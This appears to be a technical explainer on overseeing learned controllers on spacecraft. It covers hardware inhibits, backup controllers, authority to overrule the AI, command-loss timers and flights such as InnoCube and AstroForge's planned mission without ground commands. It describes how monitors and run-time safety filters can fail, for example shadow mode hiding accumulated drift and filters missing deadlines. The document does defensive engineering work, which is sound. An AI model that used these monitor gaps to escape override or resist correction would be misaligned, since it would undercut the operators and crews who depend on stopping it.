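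Current limiters cap the current in a circuit or switch it off, so that a short circuit in one valve does not take power from the others. The limit must be high enough to allow the surge that opens a valve. Limiters also make it safe to test the small explosive charges that release parachutes and other parts. NASA requires these charges to withstand one amp without firing. A test circuit may carry no more than 50 milliamps, or a tenth of the highest current known not to fire the charge, whichever is lower.

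A watchdog timer restarts a computer that has stopped responding. It is a counter in a separate circuit, which restarts the computer if the program doesn't reset the count at regular intervals. A restart can clear a temporary fault, such as a radiation upset, but a permanent fault would make the computer restart repeatedly unless the designers limit the number of restarts. The timer also doesn't check whether the commands are right. If glare caused a neural network to produce bad commands, the program running it would still reset the timer on schedule.

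A restart also takes time. One of Orion's modules can take 22 seconds, during which a capsule approaching at 10 centimetres a second would move 2.2 metres. The capsule's thruster valves should close during the restart, or a thruster that was firing when the computer froze would keep firing.

### Three inhibits

An inhibit is a physical break between a source of energy and whatever it could set off, such as an open switch between a battery and a valve. NASA calls a hazard catastrophic if it could kill or disable someone, or destroy the space station or a vehicle that carries crew. Any combination of two failures or operator errors must not cause such an event, so designers need three independent controls. Less serious hazards, such as an injury that needs medical help but does not disable the person, need only two.

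Three inhibits give much less protection if one cause can defeat them all, so NASA defines independence strictly. A single timer that removes three inhibits counts as one control, because it would remove all three if it started early. NASA also allows a block of commands from the ground to remove only one inhibit from a hazardous function.

An inhibit can also fail without visible effect, which leaves less protection than the crew believes. The crew or the ground must normally be able to monitor two of the three inhibits. Checking once per orbit, or about every 90 minutes, is enough if the hazard would take longer than that to cause harm.

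### The capsule's thrusters

The rule is easiest to apply once the imaginary capsule has docked. Firing a thruster close to the station could heat, contaminate or push the station, so NASA sets a safe distance that depends on the thrust. An accidental firing within that distance counts as a catastrophic hazard.

A capsule that burns two propellants needs at least two valves in series between each propellant's tank and the thruster, one of which isolates the tank. A capsule with a single propellant, or with thrusters beside a main spacewalking route, needs three valves in series. The valves must have three independent electrical inhibits, and the failure of one inhibit must not open more than one valve.

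Three switches could meet this requirement. The first supplies power to the tank valves, the second to the thruster valves, and the third is in the wire that carries current back from both. With any one switch stuck closed, no valve opens. With two stuck closed, either the tank valves or the thruster valves may open, but not both, so the thruster does not fire. The third switch also protects against a stray connection that bypasses one of the first two, because the current has no way back while that switch is open.

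If the learned controllers could close all three switches, one bad decision could remove all the protection. It would be safer to let the controllers operate one switch, the protection computer another and the crew the third. Then, even if all the controllers demanded thrust while the capsule was docked, two switches would still be open.

The thrusters have to fire during the approach, so the inhibits cannot all stay in place. NASA distinguishes "must not work" functions, which are dangerous if they operate at the wrong time, from "must work" functions, which are dangerous if they fail. Adding switches in series makes it less likely that a function will operate at the wrong time, but more likely that it will fail when needed. If braking depends on three switches in series, and each has a 0.01 probability of failing to close, braking fails about 3 per cent of the time. A must-work function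 needs parallel paths, so that it still works if one path fails.

In the last metres, thrust towards the station is a must-not-work function and braking is a must-work function, so designers could wire the two groups of thrusters separately. Once the capsule had reached its final closing speed, the inhibits on the forward thrusters could be restored, while the braking thrusters had two independent power supplies. Misled networks then couldn't use the forward thrusters to speed the capsule up. They could still steer it off-centre, or turn it around so that the braking thrusters pushed it towards the station. The capsule would therefore still need the protection computer's limits on position and angle.

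### Safe mode

Safe mode is a borderline case because it normally relies on software, though this software is simple and engineers usually keep it in memory that the main software cannot overwrite. If a spacecraft detects a serious problem, such as a low battery or an uncontrolled spin, it switches off nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna towards the Earth, and waits for instructions.

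A slow processor is enough to keep the solar panels pointed at the Sun, preferably one separate from the computer that runs the learned controller. The spacecraft also needs Sun sensors, gyroscopes to measure its spin, and wheels or thrusters to turn it. The Sun sensors can be crude because the power from a flat panel depends on the cosine of its angle to the Sun. An error of 10 degrees reduces the power by only 1.5 per cent, while an error of 60 degrees halves it.

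A spacecraft must point at the Earth more accurately if it uses a dish. At a typical deep-space frequency, a dish one metre across has a beam only about 2.5 degrees wide. The spacecraft would need a star tracker to find its attitude, and a clock and stored tables to work out where the Earth is. A small antenna with a wide beam avoids most of this, but carries much less data.

Safe mode suits a probe that can wait. It could also suit the capsule far from the station, if the crew's air and cooling stayed on. It would be dangerous close to the station, because turning towards the Sun doesn't slow the capsule's approach. The backup controller would have to brake and back the capsule away before entering safe mode.

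### Flight termination

If a rocket veers towards a town, a flight termination system shuts down its engines or breaks it up, so that the debris falls where it is least likely to hurt anyone. Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground sends the command by radio. An autonomous system makes the decision on board. It uses its own satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors to track the rocket, and compares the path with boundaries and rules that safety engineers set before launch. It also has its own batteries, so it can still act if the rocket's guidance computer or main power supply fails.

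Autonomous termination uses software separate from the program that steers the rocket, and that software does not learn or change its rules in flight. A learned controller could therefore steer the rocket without being able to change the boundaries that trigger termination. Some triggers are simpler, such as the broken electrical links that set off the first Ariane 5's self-destruct system.

These systems must work when needed, so they have duplicate units, but each extra unit could also fire by mistake. To prevent this, designers put several inhibits in each firing circuit. NASA (2023) describes an "arm" inhibit before the "fire" inhibits, so that a fire command has no effect until the circuit is armed.

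Suppose each circuit has an arm switch and a fire switch in series, and each switch has a 0.01 probability of closing by mistake and a 0.01 probability of failing to close on command. One circuit then fires by mistake with probability 0.0001 and fails to fire with probability 0.02. With two independent circuits, either of which can destroy the rocket, the probability of a mistaken firing is 0.0002 and the probability of a failure to fire is 0.0004. Both are lower than the 0.01 for a single switch.

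The US Space Force's range rules protect the public and the ground crew. They do not require anyone to monitor the fire inhibits in flight, because an accidental firing at that stage threatens neither group. But it could kill astronauts, so NASA concludes that the range rules cannot replace its own crew-safety rules and that a crewed rocket should meet both.

### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost as it arrived at Mars in December 1999. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown, the signal to shut down the descent engines. Shutting them down at touchdown was a sensible safeguard, since engines still running on the ground could tip a lander over. But JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) found compelling evidence that the engines had shut down too early, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*.

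The most probable explanation is that the legs produced false touchdown signals when they unfolded about 4.8 kilometres above the ground. Spaceflight Now reports that the computer shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground and the lander hit at about 80 kilometres an hour. Under Martian gravity, the fall would have taken only about two seconds. The difference between the two heights implies that the program stored the false signal and acted on it much later.

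The software was not designed to reject such signals. According to a news report by Warwick, ground tests should have revealed the problem, but engineers had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the tests with the right wiring.

Nobody can confirm this explanation, because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews reports that investigators could not tell whether the lander fired its engines for the final descent, but thought that if it did, the engines almost certainly shut down early. The board also thought it plausible that the lander lost control, that its heat shield failed, or that it came down on ground it could not survive.

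The flight software controlled the shutdown, but a circuit wired directly from the legs to the engine valves could have responded to the same false signal. Engineers could not have corrected the circuit with a software update after launch.

### When a cut-off should be able to act

The capsule could have a similar failure. Suppose a contact switch in its docking ring closes all the thruster valves when the ring touches the station, so that the thrusters cannot push against it. If vibration triggers the switch five metres away, the capsule can no longer brake and coasts into the station.

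The first protection is an arming condition. The cut-off should have no effect until the capsule is close enough to make contact, and arming it should erase any earlier signal from the switch. If the lander had discarded the signals from its unfolding legs and then checked the sensors again near the ground, it would probably have kept its engines running.

The cut-off should also require confirmation from a different kind of measurement, such as a rangefinder reading of a few centimetres. Three voting contact switches would not be enough, because one jolt could trigger them all, just as unfolding could disturb all three of the lander's legs. The system could also require the contact signal to last for half a second, during which a capsule closing at 10 centimetres a second would move five centimetres.

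Requiring confirmation makes the cut-off more likely to miss a real contact, as with a two-out-of-two vote. This is a good trade for the capsule if its thrusters are too weak to do much damage in the second or two before the crew can shut them off, but a lander might tip over in that time.

Designers also have to disable the cut-off in phases where it would do harm. The general cut-off on all the thrusters can be active while the capsule is far from the station. Once the capsule has to brake, no single sensor should be able to close the braking valves. The contact cut-off becomes active only in the last few centimetres, and the full set of inhibits returns after the latches have caught. Like the protection computer, the arming circuit needs its own evidence of which phase the capsule is in. Engineers need to test the whole sequence with the wiring that will fly, and repeat the tests after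 any correction.

### Commands that look normal

None of these devices would stop the wrong command that glare causes in the last few metres. The tank pressure, temperature and valve current are all normal. The program resets the watchdog on time, and the crew has already removed the inhibits that would prevent manoeuvring. The thrusters carry out the controller's commands correctly, but those commands move the capsule towards the wrong place.

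Hardware can still limit the harm from such a command. Small thrusters change a spacecraft's speed slowly, which gives the other safeguards more time to act. Limiting a heater's power so that it can't overheat its propellant works on the same principle. A timer circuit could also end any firing after five seconds. The capsule accelerates at 0.02 m/s², so one firing could then change its speed by at most 10 centimetres a second.

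However, a controller could fire repeatedly without any single firing exceeding the limit. The timer would also interrupt an emergency stop from 1.98 metres a second, which takes 99 seconds of continuous braking. To distinguish a harmful firing from a necessary one, the circuit would have to measure range and closing speed, as the protection computer does.

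## Who can overrule an AI system in orbit?

Besides its three learned controllers, the imaginary capsule has hardware cut-offs, a backup controller, a crew and a control room on Earth, and their commands can conflict. While the backup is braking, a cut-off might close the thruster valves or an astronaut might push the hand controller forward. Designers therefore have to settle the fallback authority before launch, which covers who may take control from the main controller and how control returns afterwards.

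### Ranking the commands

| Holder | What it can do | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cut-offs | Close the thruster valves | Act at once, without software | Cannot brake |
| Backup controller | Brake, back away, hold steady | Acts within about a second, and engineers have checked it | Covers only the dangers that engineers wrote down |
| Crew | Fly by hand or close the valves | Can recognise a danger nobody planned for | May need more time than there is |
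| Ground | Send any command, including new software | Has more people, records and time | The signal may be late or absent |
| Learned controllers | Fly the whole approach | Can dock without help | May be wrong without any sign of it |

No fixed ranking of these holders works for the whole flight. If the cut-offs ranked highest, a faulty sensor could close the valves while the backup was braking five metres from the station. An astronaut who bumped the hand controller could also interrupt the braking if the crew ranked highest.

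Designers can rank the commands instead, as priority logic does for a reactor's valves. Far from the station, "close the valves" takes precedence, and in the last few metres "brake" does. "Move forward" ranks last at every distance, so any holder of command authority can block it. The crew need to be able to override this ranking, because backing away could hurt an astronaut working behind the capsule whom the backup has no data on. On the Shuttle, only the crew could switch to the backup, and Orion's crew can fly manually at any time. The crew's override could require an astronaut to hold down a guarded switch, so that an accidental bump would not trigger it.

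### Taking control and giving it back

Each additional person or system that can stop an approach adds needless stops. If the cut-offs, the backup, the crew and ground control each mistakenly stop 1 per cent of good dockings, independently of one another, about 4 per cent of good dockings will be stopped.

Each person or system that can overrule the AI also needs its own evidence. Ground controllers normally see the capsule through data from its computers, so if all three networks get the station's position wrong, the control room's display may be wrong too. Controllers can correct that mistake only if they also receive readings from the backup's separate rangefinder.

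The doubts about the network remain after the backup has brought the capsule to a stop. The network should not decide for itself when to resume, because the flaw that caused its mistake may also affect its judgement of whether it has recovered. Nobody has time to investigate in the last few metres, so the backup should take the capsule out to a safe distance, where the crew or the ground can decide.

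An article in Eurasia Review recommends writing such permissions as precise limits that the onboard computer can check. These would cover where the craft may go, which kinds of action it may take, how much propellant it must keep in reserve and which decisions need new approval. After losing and recovering its position, a rover could resume its route inside the approved corridor, but could not enter ground that nobody had assessed. Permissions can also be too narrow. A rover that needs approval from Earth before using its instruments will miss events that last only a few minutes, so the article suggests authorising some kinds of observation in advance, with a limit on how much power or time they may use.

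### Timers for a silent Earth

A command-loss timer measures how long a spacecraft has gone without a valid command from Earth. Each valid command resets it. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft behaves as though its own radio or pointing may have failed. It might switch to a spare receiver, turn an antenna towards Earth and enter safe mode. On a deep-space probe, the limit is typically days or longer.

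Unlike a watchdog, a command-loss timer checks whether people can still reach the spacecraft, and tries to restore the link if they can't. It does not check whether the main controller is flying the spacecraft well.

The timer's limit has to be longer than any planned loss of contact. Orion lost contact for about 40 minutes while it was behind the Moon, so a 30-minute timer would have run out even though nothing was wrong. Engineers may also have to suspend the timer during an engine burn or a landing, when entering safe mode could destroy the vehicle.

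A timer could make the capsule brake if a regular signal from the ground stopped during the approach. With a limit of 60 seconds and a closing speed of 10 centimetres a second, the capsule would travel six metres before the timer ran out and another 25 centimetres while it braked. If the signal stopped when the capsule was closer than 6.25 metres, the timer would act too late to prevent a collision. The learned controllers must not be able to reset the timer, or a faulty one could prevent the ground from taking control.

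The same device can put a time limit on a learned controller's authority. The controller flies for an agreed period and then needs new permission, rather than flying until somebody objects. The limit still works when the person who would object has lost contact with the spacecraft.

### Commands that arrive too late

Restoring the link creates a different danger, because a delayed command may no longer be safe when it arrives. Suppose the capsule is 20 metres from the station when the ground sends the command "move forward 10 metres". The link drops, and the command waits in a relay satellite. Meanwhile, the capsule continues under its existing permission and stops eight metres from the station. If it then receives the old command and carries it out, it hits the station.

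Networks designed for interrupted space links can delete a message after a set time, but a message that has not expired may still be unsuitable for the spacecraft's current state, according to Eurasia Review. The article recommends that the spacecraft and the ground first compare which commands the craft has carried out, which permissions have expired and how the craft is now configured. The spacecraft could also reject stale commands itself if each command included the conditions under which it is valid, such as a range between 19 and 21 metres. The spacecraft should record the rule, sensor readings and software version behind each decision so that people can check what it did while they could not monitor it.

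### Remote Agent: the ground steps in

Remote Agent was NASA software that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried out the plan and diagnosed faults. It reasoned from models that engineers had written, so it was not a learned controller. In May 1999 NASA gave it control of the Deep Space 1 probe.

Partway through the experiment, Remote Agent failed to switch off the engine on schedule. According to NASA's reports, two of its processes were each waiting for a signal from the other, because of a timing error that ground tests had not triggered. The engineers collected data, stopped Remote Agent from the ground and returned the probe to its ordinary software. A few days later they gave Remote Agent control again with a shorter plan, and it completed the remaining objectives. They had not corrected the error because they judged it very unlikely to recur.

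Ground control was the right authority here partly because the failure's effects built up slowly. The ion engine pushed a probe of nearly half a tonne with less than a tenth of a newton, so an extra hour of thrust changed its speed by less than one metre a second. The engineers had time to work out what had happened and decide whether to run the program again. They would not have had that time if a chemical engine had stuck on during a docking.

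### DART: nobody can step in

DART, a NASA spacecraft launched in April 2005, was supposed to approach an old communications satellite and manoeuvre around it for a day without help. It could send data to the ground but could not receive commands.

NASA's accident investigators found that DART's estimate of its position kept drifting too far from its measurements. Each time, the software discarded the estimate and started again, using a satellite-navigation receiver whose speed readings were wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Each restart reintroduced the error, and the corrections used up propellant. Controllers could see that DART was using propellant too quickly but could do nothing about it. DART hit the satellite at about 1.5 metres a second. A few minutes later, about 11 hours into the mission, it ran low on propellant and began to retire itself.

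DART's collision-avoidance function had authority to act, but it used the same position and speed data as the navigation system, so it had no independent way to tell when it should. Even a perfect backup controller would have misjudged the distance needed to stop if it had used DART's speed readings.

A command receiver might not have saved DART's mission, because ground controllers would have had to recognise the problem and choose a manoeuvre that did not depend on the faulty navigation. But the propellant readings were a warning independent of DART's position estimate, and a simple order to stop manoeuvring near the satellite could have been enough.

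### InnoCube's neural controller

On 30 October 2025, a neural network turned InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) write in *LeLaR* that, as far as they know, the network was the first AI-based controller to orient a spacecraft in orbit. An earlier European project had planned a partial test but limited the fully AI-controlled version to simulations and ground tests.

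The network received 39 numbers each second, including the satellite's attitude error, its rate of turn and the speeds of its reaction wheels, and returned a torque command for each of the three wheels. It learned entirely in simulation, by trial and error. In the first test it brought the satellite to within one degree of its target on every axis after 114 seconds, then held it there for more than four and a half minutes.

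The researchers limited the network's authority. The software cut back any command that exceeded their caps on the wheels' speed and torque. A separate module, the Safety Cage, monitored the satellite in parallel and would switch the network off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or broke another limit. The satellite would then idle until an operator reset it. Experiments without live supervision could last no more than 15 minutes.

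InnoCube can idle safely because the solar panels on all its long sides collect enough power even while it tumbles. This fallback was much simpler than the capsule's because the conventional controller did not have to take over.

The researchers also retrained the network to keep it within the limits. The first version had trained with no limit on its turn rate, and on a large turn it might have exceeded 20 degrees a second and lost control to the Safety Cage. The retraining added a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second. The Safety Cage did not intervene in any experiment, so the flights show that the network stayed within the limits, but they did not test the takeover.

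In December 2025 the researchers compared the retrained network with the satellite's conventional controller. They counted a manoeuvre as successful if the satellite stayed within one degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds.

| | Neural network | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven manoeuvres, six of them the same 120-degree turn | 7 successful | 3 successful |
| Six varied manoeuvres | 6 successful | 2 successful |
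| Smallest threshold tested at which every manoeuvre succeeded | 1 degree | 1.8 degrees (repeated), 2 degrees (varied) |

This comparison is weak evidence that learned controllers point more accurately in general. The conventional controller's strictest requirement was to point within 17 degrees, and nobody had tuned it for high accuracy, while the network had been trained specifically to get within one degree. When the conventional controller succeeded at the repeated turn, it took about as long as the network and gave smoother commands.

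The figures also come from gyroscopes alone. Each controller acted to cancel the error the gyroscopes measured, so the results do not include drift in the gyroscopes themselves. Accuracy could be worse when a camera or antenna has to point at a real target.

The more useful finding is that the network worked despite faults missing from its simulator. The wheels sometimes failed to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after starting, and their measured speeds jumped by more than 150 revolutions a minute. All six repeated turns succeeded, though they took 69 seconds on average in orbit, compared with 37 in simulation. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) goes too far in concluding that AI can be reliable in safety-critical missions, because the satellite could tumble harmlessly if the network failed.

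### Safeguards in shadow mode

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) reported a similar flight in July 2026. It said engineers uploaded a neural network to a small satellite, and within a single orbit the network turned the satellite towards its objective without human intervention and avoided hazardous conditions. The announcement gives no accuracy figures.

The flight also carried two kinds of safeguard. One was a watchdog, here meaning a program that could detect when a network was approaching an unverified situation and request a switch to a backup. The other was a set of guardrails, a form of runtime assurance that could intervene near set limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so their commands had no effect on the satellite.

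Engineers more often run a new controller in shadow mode while a trusted one flies the spacecraft, but in AFRL's test the network had control while the new safeguards ran in shadow mode. The announcement does not describe what would have stopped the network if it had failed. The new safeguards could not have done so, though the satellite presumably kept some conventional protection.

Shadow mode is a good way to count false takeovers. If a guardrail calls for ten takeovers in flight and nothing was wrong in nine of those cases, engineers can correct the guardrail before it interrupts a mission. But shadow mode cannot show that a takeover would work, because the backup never has to recover the satellite.

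When the system being tested is a controller, shadow mode hides errors that build up over time. Suppose the capsule's conventional controller flies while a network in shadow mode commands 0.001 m/s² too much forward acceleration. The error is a twentieth of the thrusters' maximum, so each command looks almost right. If the network were in control, after 100 seconds the capsule would be moving 10 centimetres a second too fast and would be five metres too far forward. In shadow mode, the conventional controller keeps the capsule on its path, so the network starts every step from a good position and the drift never appears. A simulation that starts from the recorded flight and then gives the network control can reveal the problem if the simulator is accurate.

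### Commands that need approval

Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, reported another test in August 2026 with the simulation company Sedaro and the satellite operator NOVI Space. Its Hivemind software ran on one real satellite, which led five virtual ones. Hivemind scheduled the group's activities, a slower job than steering, by balancing imaging against battery charge, pointing and the condition of the spacecraft.

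Sedaro's program, SAFE, had to approve Hivemind's commands. In an earlier test in orbit, SAFE used 150 simulations of its host satellite's systems to predict the effects of its decisions, according to Sedaro. The satellite carried out 189 approved commands over 24 hours, or about one every eight minutes. That pace leaves far more time for a simulation than a docking does.

The companies do not report how many commands SAFE rejected. If it rejected none, the test shows that the two programs can work together, but it does not show that SAFE would stop a harmful command. The figures also come from companies that sell the technology.

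NASA kept more of the authority on Earth when it used AI to plan drives for the Perseverance rover. According to Eurasia Review, a generative AI system on the ground proposed points along the route, and engineers checked them in a detailed simulation of the rover, called a digital twin, before sending them to Mars. The AI system could not command the rover directly, and the engineers could reject a bad plan before it was sent. The rover still had to navigate for itself between updates. This approach works for a rover that can wait a day for its route, but not for a capsule that needs a new command every second.

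| Mission | What the AI did | Who or what could overrule it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InnoCube, 2025 | Turned the satellite | Limits on the wheels, the Safety Cage and operators | All 13 compared manoeuvres succeeded, with no takeover |
| AFRL satellite, 2026 | Turned the satellite | Not described; the new safeguards had no authority | Reached its objective within one orbit |
| NOVI satellite, 2026 | Scheduled activities | SAFE, which approved commands | Carried out 189 approved commands |
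| Perseverance, 2026 | Proposed routes on Earth | Engineers, before upload | The rover drove the AI-planned routes |

None of the published accounts of these missions describes voting among several learned controllers, although voting among conventional computers has decades of flight history. InnoCube could store several networks but used only one at a time, and AFRL describes a single network. A separate program, SAFE, checked and approved Hivemind's commands without a majority vote.

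### AstroForge's one-way spacecraft

AstroForge, an asteroid-mining company in California, wants to remove ground controllers from the order of precedence. Wall (2026) reports in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* that the company has developed Solo, a system that runs on top of conventional flight software. Solo is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. AstroForge plans to run it first in shadow mode on a spacecraft called DeepSpace-2. Solo would then control a second spacecraft, Autonomy-1. The company says that once Autonomy-1 leaves the rocket, it will complete its whole mission without a command from Earth, with data flowing only towards the ground.

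DART attempted much the same thing in 2005, for a planned 24 hours, so the novelty would be in finishing.

The order of the two flights is now in doubt. DeepSpace-2 is due to travel with IM-3, a lunar mission by Intuitive Machines. In November 2026 the company was still aiming to launch IM-3 in March or April 2027, according to Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* and Asianet Newsable's *LUNR CEO Highlights ‘Record’ Q3*. So DeepSpace-2 had apparently not launched by that November, although AstroForge's website in September gave its launch date as both the fourth quarter of 2026 and 2027.

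Autonomy-1 is to fly on the first launch of a new Stoke Space rocket. *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (Dinner, 2026) reports that the company is targeting early 2027 for that launch. If both dates hold, Solo could take control of Autonomy-1 before completing, or even starting, its shadow trial. First launches are often late, so a delay may happen to restore the original order, but it would be safer for AstroForge to make Autonomy-1's flight conditional on the shadow results.

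AstroForge has practical reasons for wanting less contact with the ground. It describes DeepSpace-2 as cheap, autonomous and built to fly often, which would be harder to achieve if every craft needed a large control team and hours of antenna time. Its previous spacecraft, Odin, cost $3.5 million and took ten months to build. Engadget's *The first private asteroid mission probe is probably lost in deep space* reports that AstroForge lost contact with Odin shortly after its launch in February 2025, and that its main ground station in Australia had technical problems. A spacecraft that could operate without instructions might have survived those problems. But AstroForge also said that something may have gone wrong on Odin itself, and autonomy would help with that only if the onboard system could diagnose and repair the fault.

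Removing the receiver would also keep out intruders and stop operators from sending a wrong command. Suppose the onboard system meets a problem it cannot solve in 10 per cent of missions, and the ground could rescue three in ten of those. The override then saves 3 per cent of missions, so removing it makes sense only if operator mistakes and intruders would otherwise ruin more than 3 per cent. For a new controller on a first flight, the share of missions with a problem it cannot solve could easily be higher than 10 per cent.

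AstroForge could get most of the benefit with a restricted receiver that accepts only a few signed commands, such as "restart", "enter safe mode" and "return to conventional control". If nobody used them, the mission would still demonstrate complete autonomy and give the same evidence about the controller as a flight with no override. The ground could still rescue the spacecraft if the controller failed.

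Without a receiver, only the conventional software beneath Solo could overrule it. If that software can refuse Solo's commands and take control based on its own evidence, the spacecraft has something like a Simplex architecture. If it only passes the commands to the thrusters, nothing can overrule Solo.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their companies' space activities, which they must authorise and continually supervise. Eurasia Review argues that supervision does not require constant control from Earth, and suggests that companies declare before launch which decisions the craft may take alone, when that permission ends and what record it will send back. A one-way link would let AstroForge return the record. It is much harder to settle whether a government is supervising a spacecraft that it can watch but has no way of stopping.

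The risk may be acceptable for an uncrewed probe far from other spacecraft, where the most likely loss is the probe itself. It would not be acceptable for the docking capsule, because NASA's rules for crewed vehicles require that the crew or ground controllers be able to intervene to prevent a catastrophe.

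## How much capability does the protection cost?

Extra channels, monitors and backups add mass, draw power and take up computing time. A safety filter can also make a spacecraft fly more slowly or use more propellant, and a backup that takes over when nothing is wrong can end a good approach. A learned controller is worth having only if its benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### Power and mass

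Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, tested learned controllers and safety filters on four small computers. The smallest, Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, draws 7 to 15 watts, so three channels would need at most 45 watts. If the capsule's approach takes ten hours, the two extra boards use up to 300 watt-hours, which would add 2 kilograms of battery at 150 watt-hours per kilogram.

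Each channel also needs its own camera, rangefinder, motion sensors and cooling, which together could easily weigh more than the board and its share of the battery. A crew capsule can carry the extra mass without difficulty, but the battery alone would add almost half to the mass of a satellite like InnoCube.

### Computing time

The processor tests used the spacecraft-inspection task described earlier. The network had two layers of 256 units and received up to 11 inputs, such as the spacecraft's position and speed, so it had only about 70,000 parameters. The researchers estimated that the spacecraft would need no more than ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds to compute each one.

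The network alone easily met this requirement. On the three commercial boards, it typically took about 1 millisecond and never more than 5.3. On the Unibap iX10, which tolerates some radiation, it typically took 0.025 milliseconds and never more than 0.16. Much of the difference probably comes from the software, because the researchers used C++ on the Unibap board and Python, a slower language, on the others.

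The filters took longer. One used a formula for the safe set, and another simulated the backup's path over the next 20 seconds. A third checked the state one step ahead, which required a nonlinear solver. The table gives the longest combined run time of the network and filter.

| Filter | Two commercial boards | Unibap iX10 | Always within 100 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for the safe set | 15 ms | 2 ms | Yes |
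| Simulation of the backup's path | 45 ms | 10 ms | Yes |
| One-step check with a nonlinear solver | 1,925 ms | 60,000 ms | No |

The researchers stopped the solver after 60 seconds, which would be far too late for a capsule in the last few metres. But its typical time on the Unibap board was only 4 to 13 milliseconds, so an average would have hidden the problem.

The solver's speed also depended on the network. The solver on the Unibap board took at most 62 milliseconds when the network received all 11 inputs, but it reached the 60-second limit with a network that received only six. Dunlap and colleagues found that the solver finishes sooner when the network's commands are already safe, so this kind of filter may be slowest when the learned controller performs worst. The capsule would need a separate timer that gives control to the backup whenever the filter misses its deadline.

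The paper concludes that everything except the nonlinear filter met the deadline, but two results from tests of the filters alone contradict this. On the Orin Nano, the formula-based filter took up to 148 milliseconds. The spread of the results implies that only one run in 1,000 was this slow, but at ten commands a second, that rate would mean a missed deadline about every 100 seconds. The other result, 543 milliseconds for the simulation-based filter on the Jetson AGX Xavier, is probably a mistake in the table. The whole row closely resembles the nonlinear filter's results, and the simulation-based filter took less than 9 milliseconds when it ran with the network.

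A plain switch can need even less computing. In a simulated docking, *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) found that a switch based on a formula for the safe set was the fastest of four methods.

### Hardened processors

None of the four boards was radiation-hardened, the most resistant kind. The RAD750, the hardened processor that has dominated spaceflight for nearly two decades, runs at 200 megahertz at most, according to Tech Times' *NASA's New Radiation-Hardened Chip* (2026). The Unibap board runs at up to 3,600 megahertz.

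The RAD750 would take about a third of a millisecond to do the inspection network's 70,000 multiplications if it did one per clock cycle. The network would meet its deadline even if the actual time were 20 times longer. But a network that finds the docking port in camera images might need a billion multiplications per image, which would take at least five seconds. The RAD750 could probably run a small network that steers from a known position, but not a large one that works out the position from images.

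NASA expects its new hardened processor to change this. NASA's *Hello Universe* gives the design goal as up to 100 times the computing capacity of current spaceflight computers, and reports early indications of 500 times. If the camera network got the full benefit, its processing time would fall from five seconds to 50 or even 10 milliseconds. But a speed-up on one set of tests may not carry over to a different program.

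In May 2026 the chip was not yet certified for flight and had no confirmed mission, according to Tech Times. On 27 October, EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026) reported that the manufacturer had tested it to twice its rated radiation dose. That test was for damage that builds up over time, not the bit flips that make redundant computers disagree.

The new chip's efficiency could matter more for redundancy than its speed. *Enabling Reliable, Fault-Tolerant Autonomous Lunar Habitats with High-Performance Spaceflight Computing* (Mikaelian, 2026) puts its performance per watt at 100 times that of older hardened processors. If that is right, three channels could do far more work than one does now and still use less power. This figure is also a forecast, because the paper proposes the chip for future lunar habitats.

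### Three small networks or one large one

The 45 watts for three Orin Nanos could instead power one Jetson AGX Orin, which can run on 15 to 60 watts. The larger board has no advantage for the inspection network, which it ran in about 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 0.8 on the Nano. With a network this small, designers can have three channels without losing accuracy.

With a large camera network, the processor may have to read millions of numbers from memory for every image. The AGX Orin reads memory three times as fast as the Nano, so it could run a network roughly three times as large in the same time. The designers then have to choose between one large network and a vote among three small ones.

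Take the three networks from the earlier voting example, each wrong in 5 per cent of approaches. If they behave identically in a share s of all approaches and err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong with probability

0.05s + 0.00725(1 − s)

The large network has to do better than this to beat the vote.

| Approaches in which the small networks behave identically | Majority's error rate | Improvement the large network needs over a small one |
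|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 6.9 times fewer errors |
| 25% | 1.8% | 2.8 times fewer |
| 50% | 2.9% | 1.7 times fewer |
| All | 5.0% | Any improvement |

Tripling a network's size is unlikely to make its errors seven times rarer, so a vote among three small networks makes fewer errors than one large network if the small ones fail independently. If tripling the size halves the errors, the large network does better once s is above about 42 per cent. Networks trained on similar pictures could well share that proportion of their errors, and in the driving-simulator tests described earlier the best single network did better than a majority vote of three.

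The large network also runs on a single board, so if that board fails, the capsule has to rely on the backup. There is also no second network whose disagreement could serve as a warning. Designers could instead split the same power budget, giving 30 watts to a large network that flies the capsule and 15 to a small, separately trained one that checks the large network's position estimate. The large network would then have to be somewhat smaller or run more slowly.

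### What safety limits do to performance

In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks in simulation to inspect a spacecraft, with and without a filter that enforced limits on position, speed, attitude, temperature and power. Ten networks of each kind then flew the same 100 test cases. Delta-v is the total change of speed from the thrusters, a measure of propellant use.

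| | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Delta-v | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Duration | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Time in breach of any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |

Both kinds of network typically completed the inspection, but those with the filter used 46 per cent more delta-v and took 8 per cent longer. In return, they were much safer. Most of the unfiltered craft's breaches were of a speed limit that tightened near the target, but for about 1 per cent of the time it also broke a rule meant to ensure that it would drift clear of the target if its thrusters stopped. The filtered craft never broke that rule. It broke other limits only when two conflicted and the filter relaxed the less important one.

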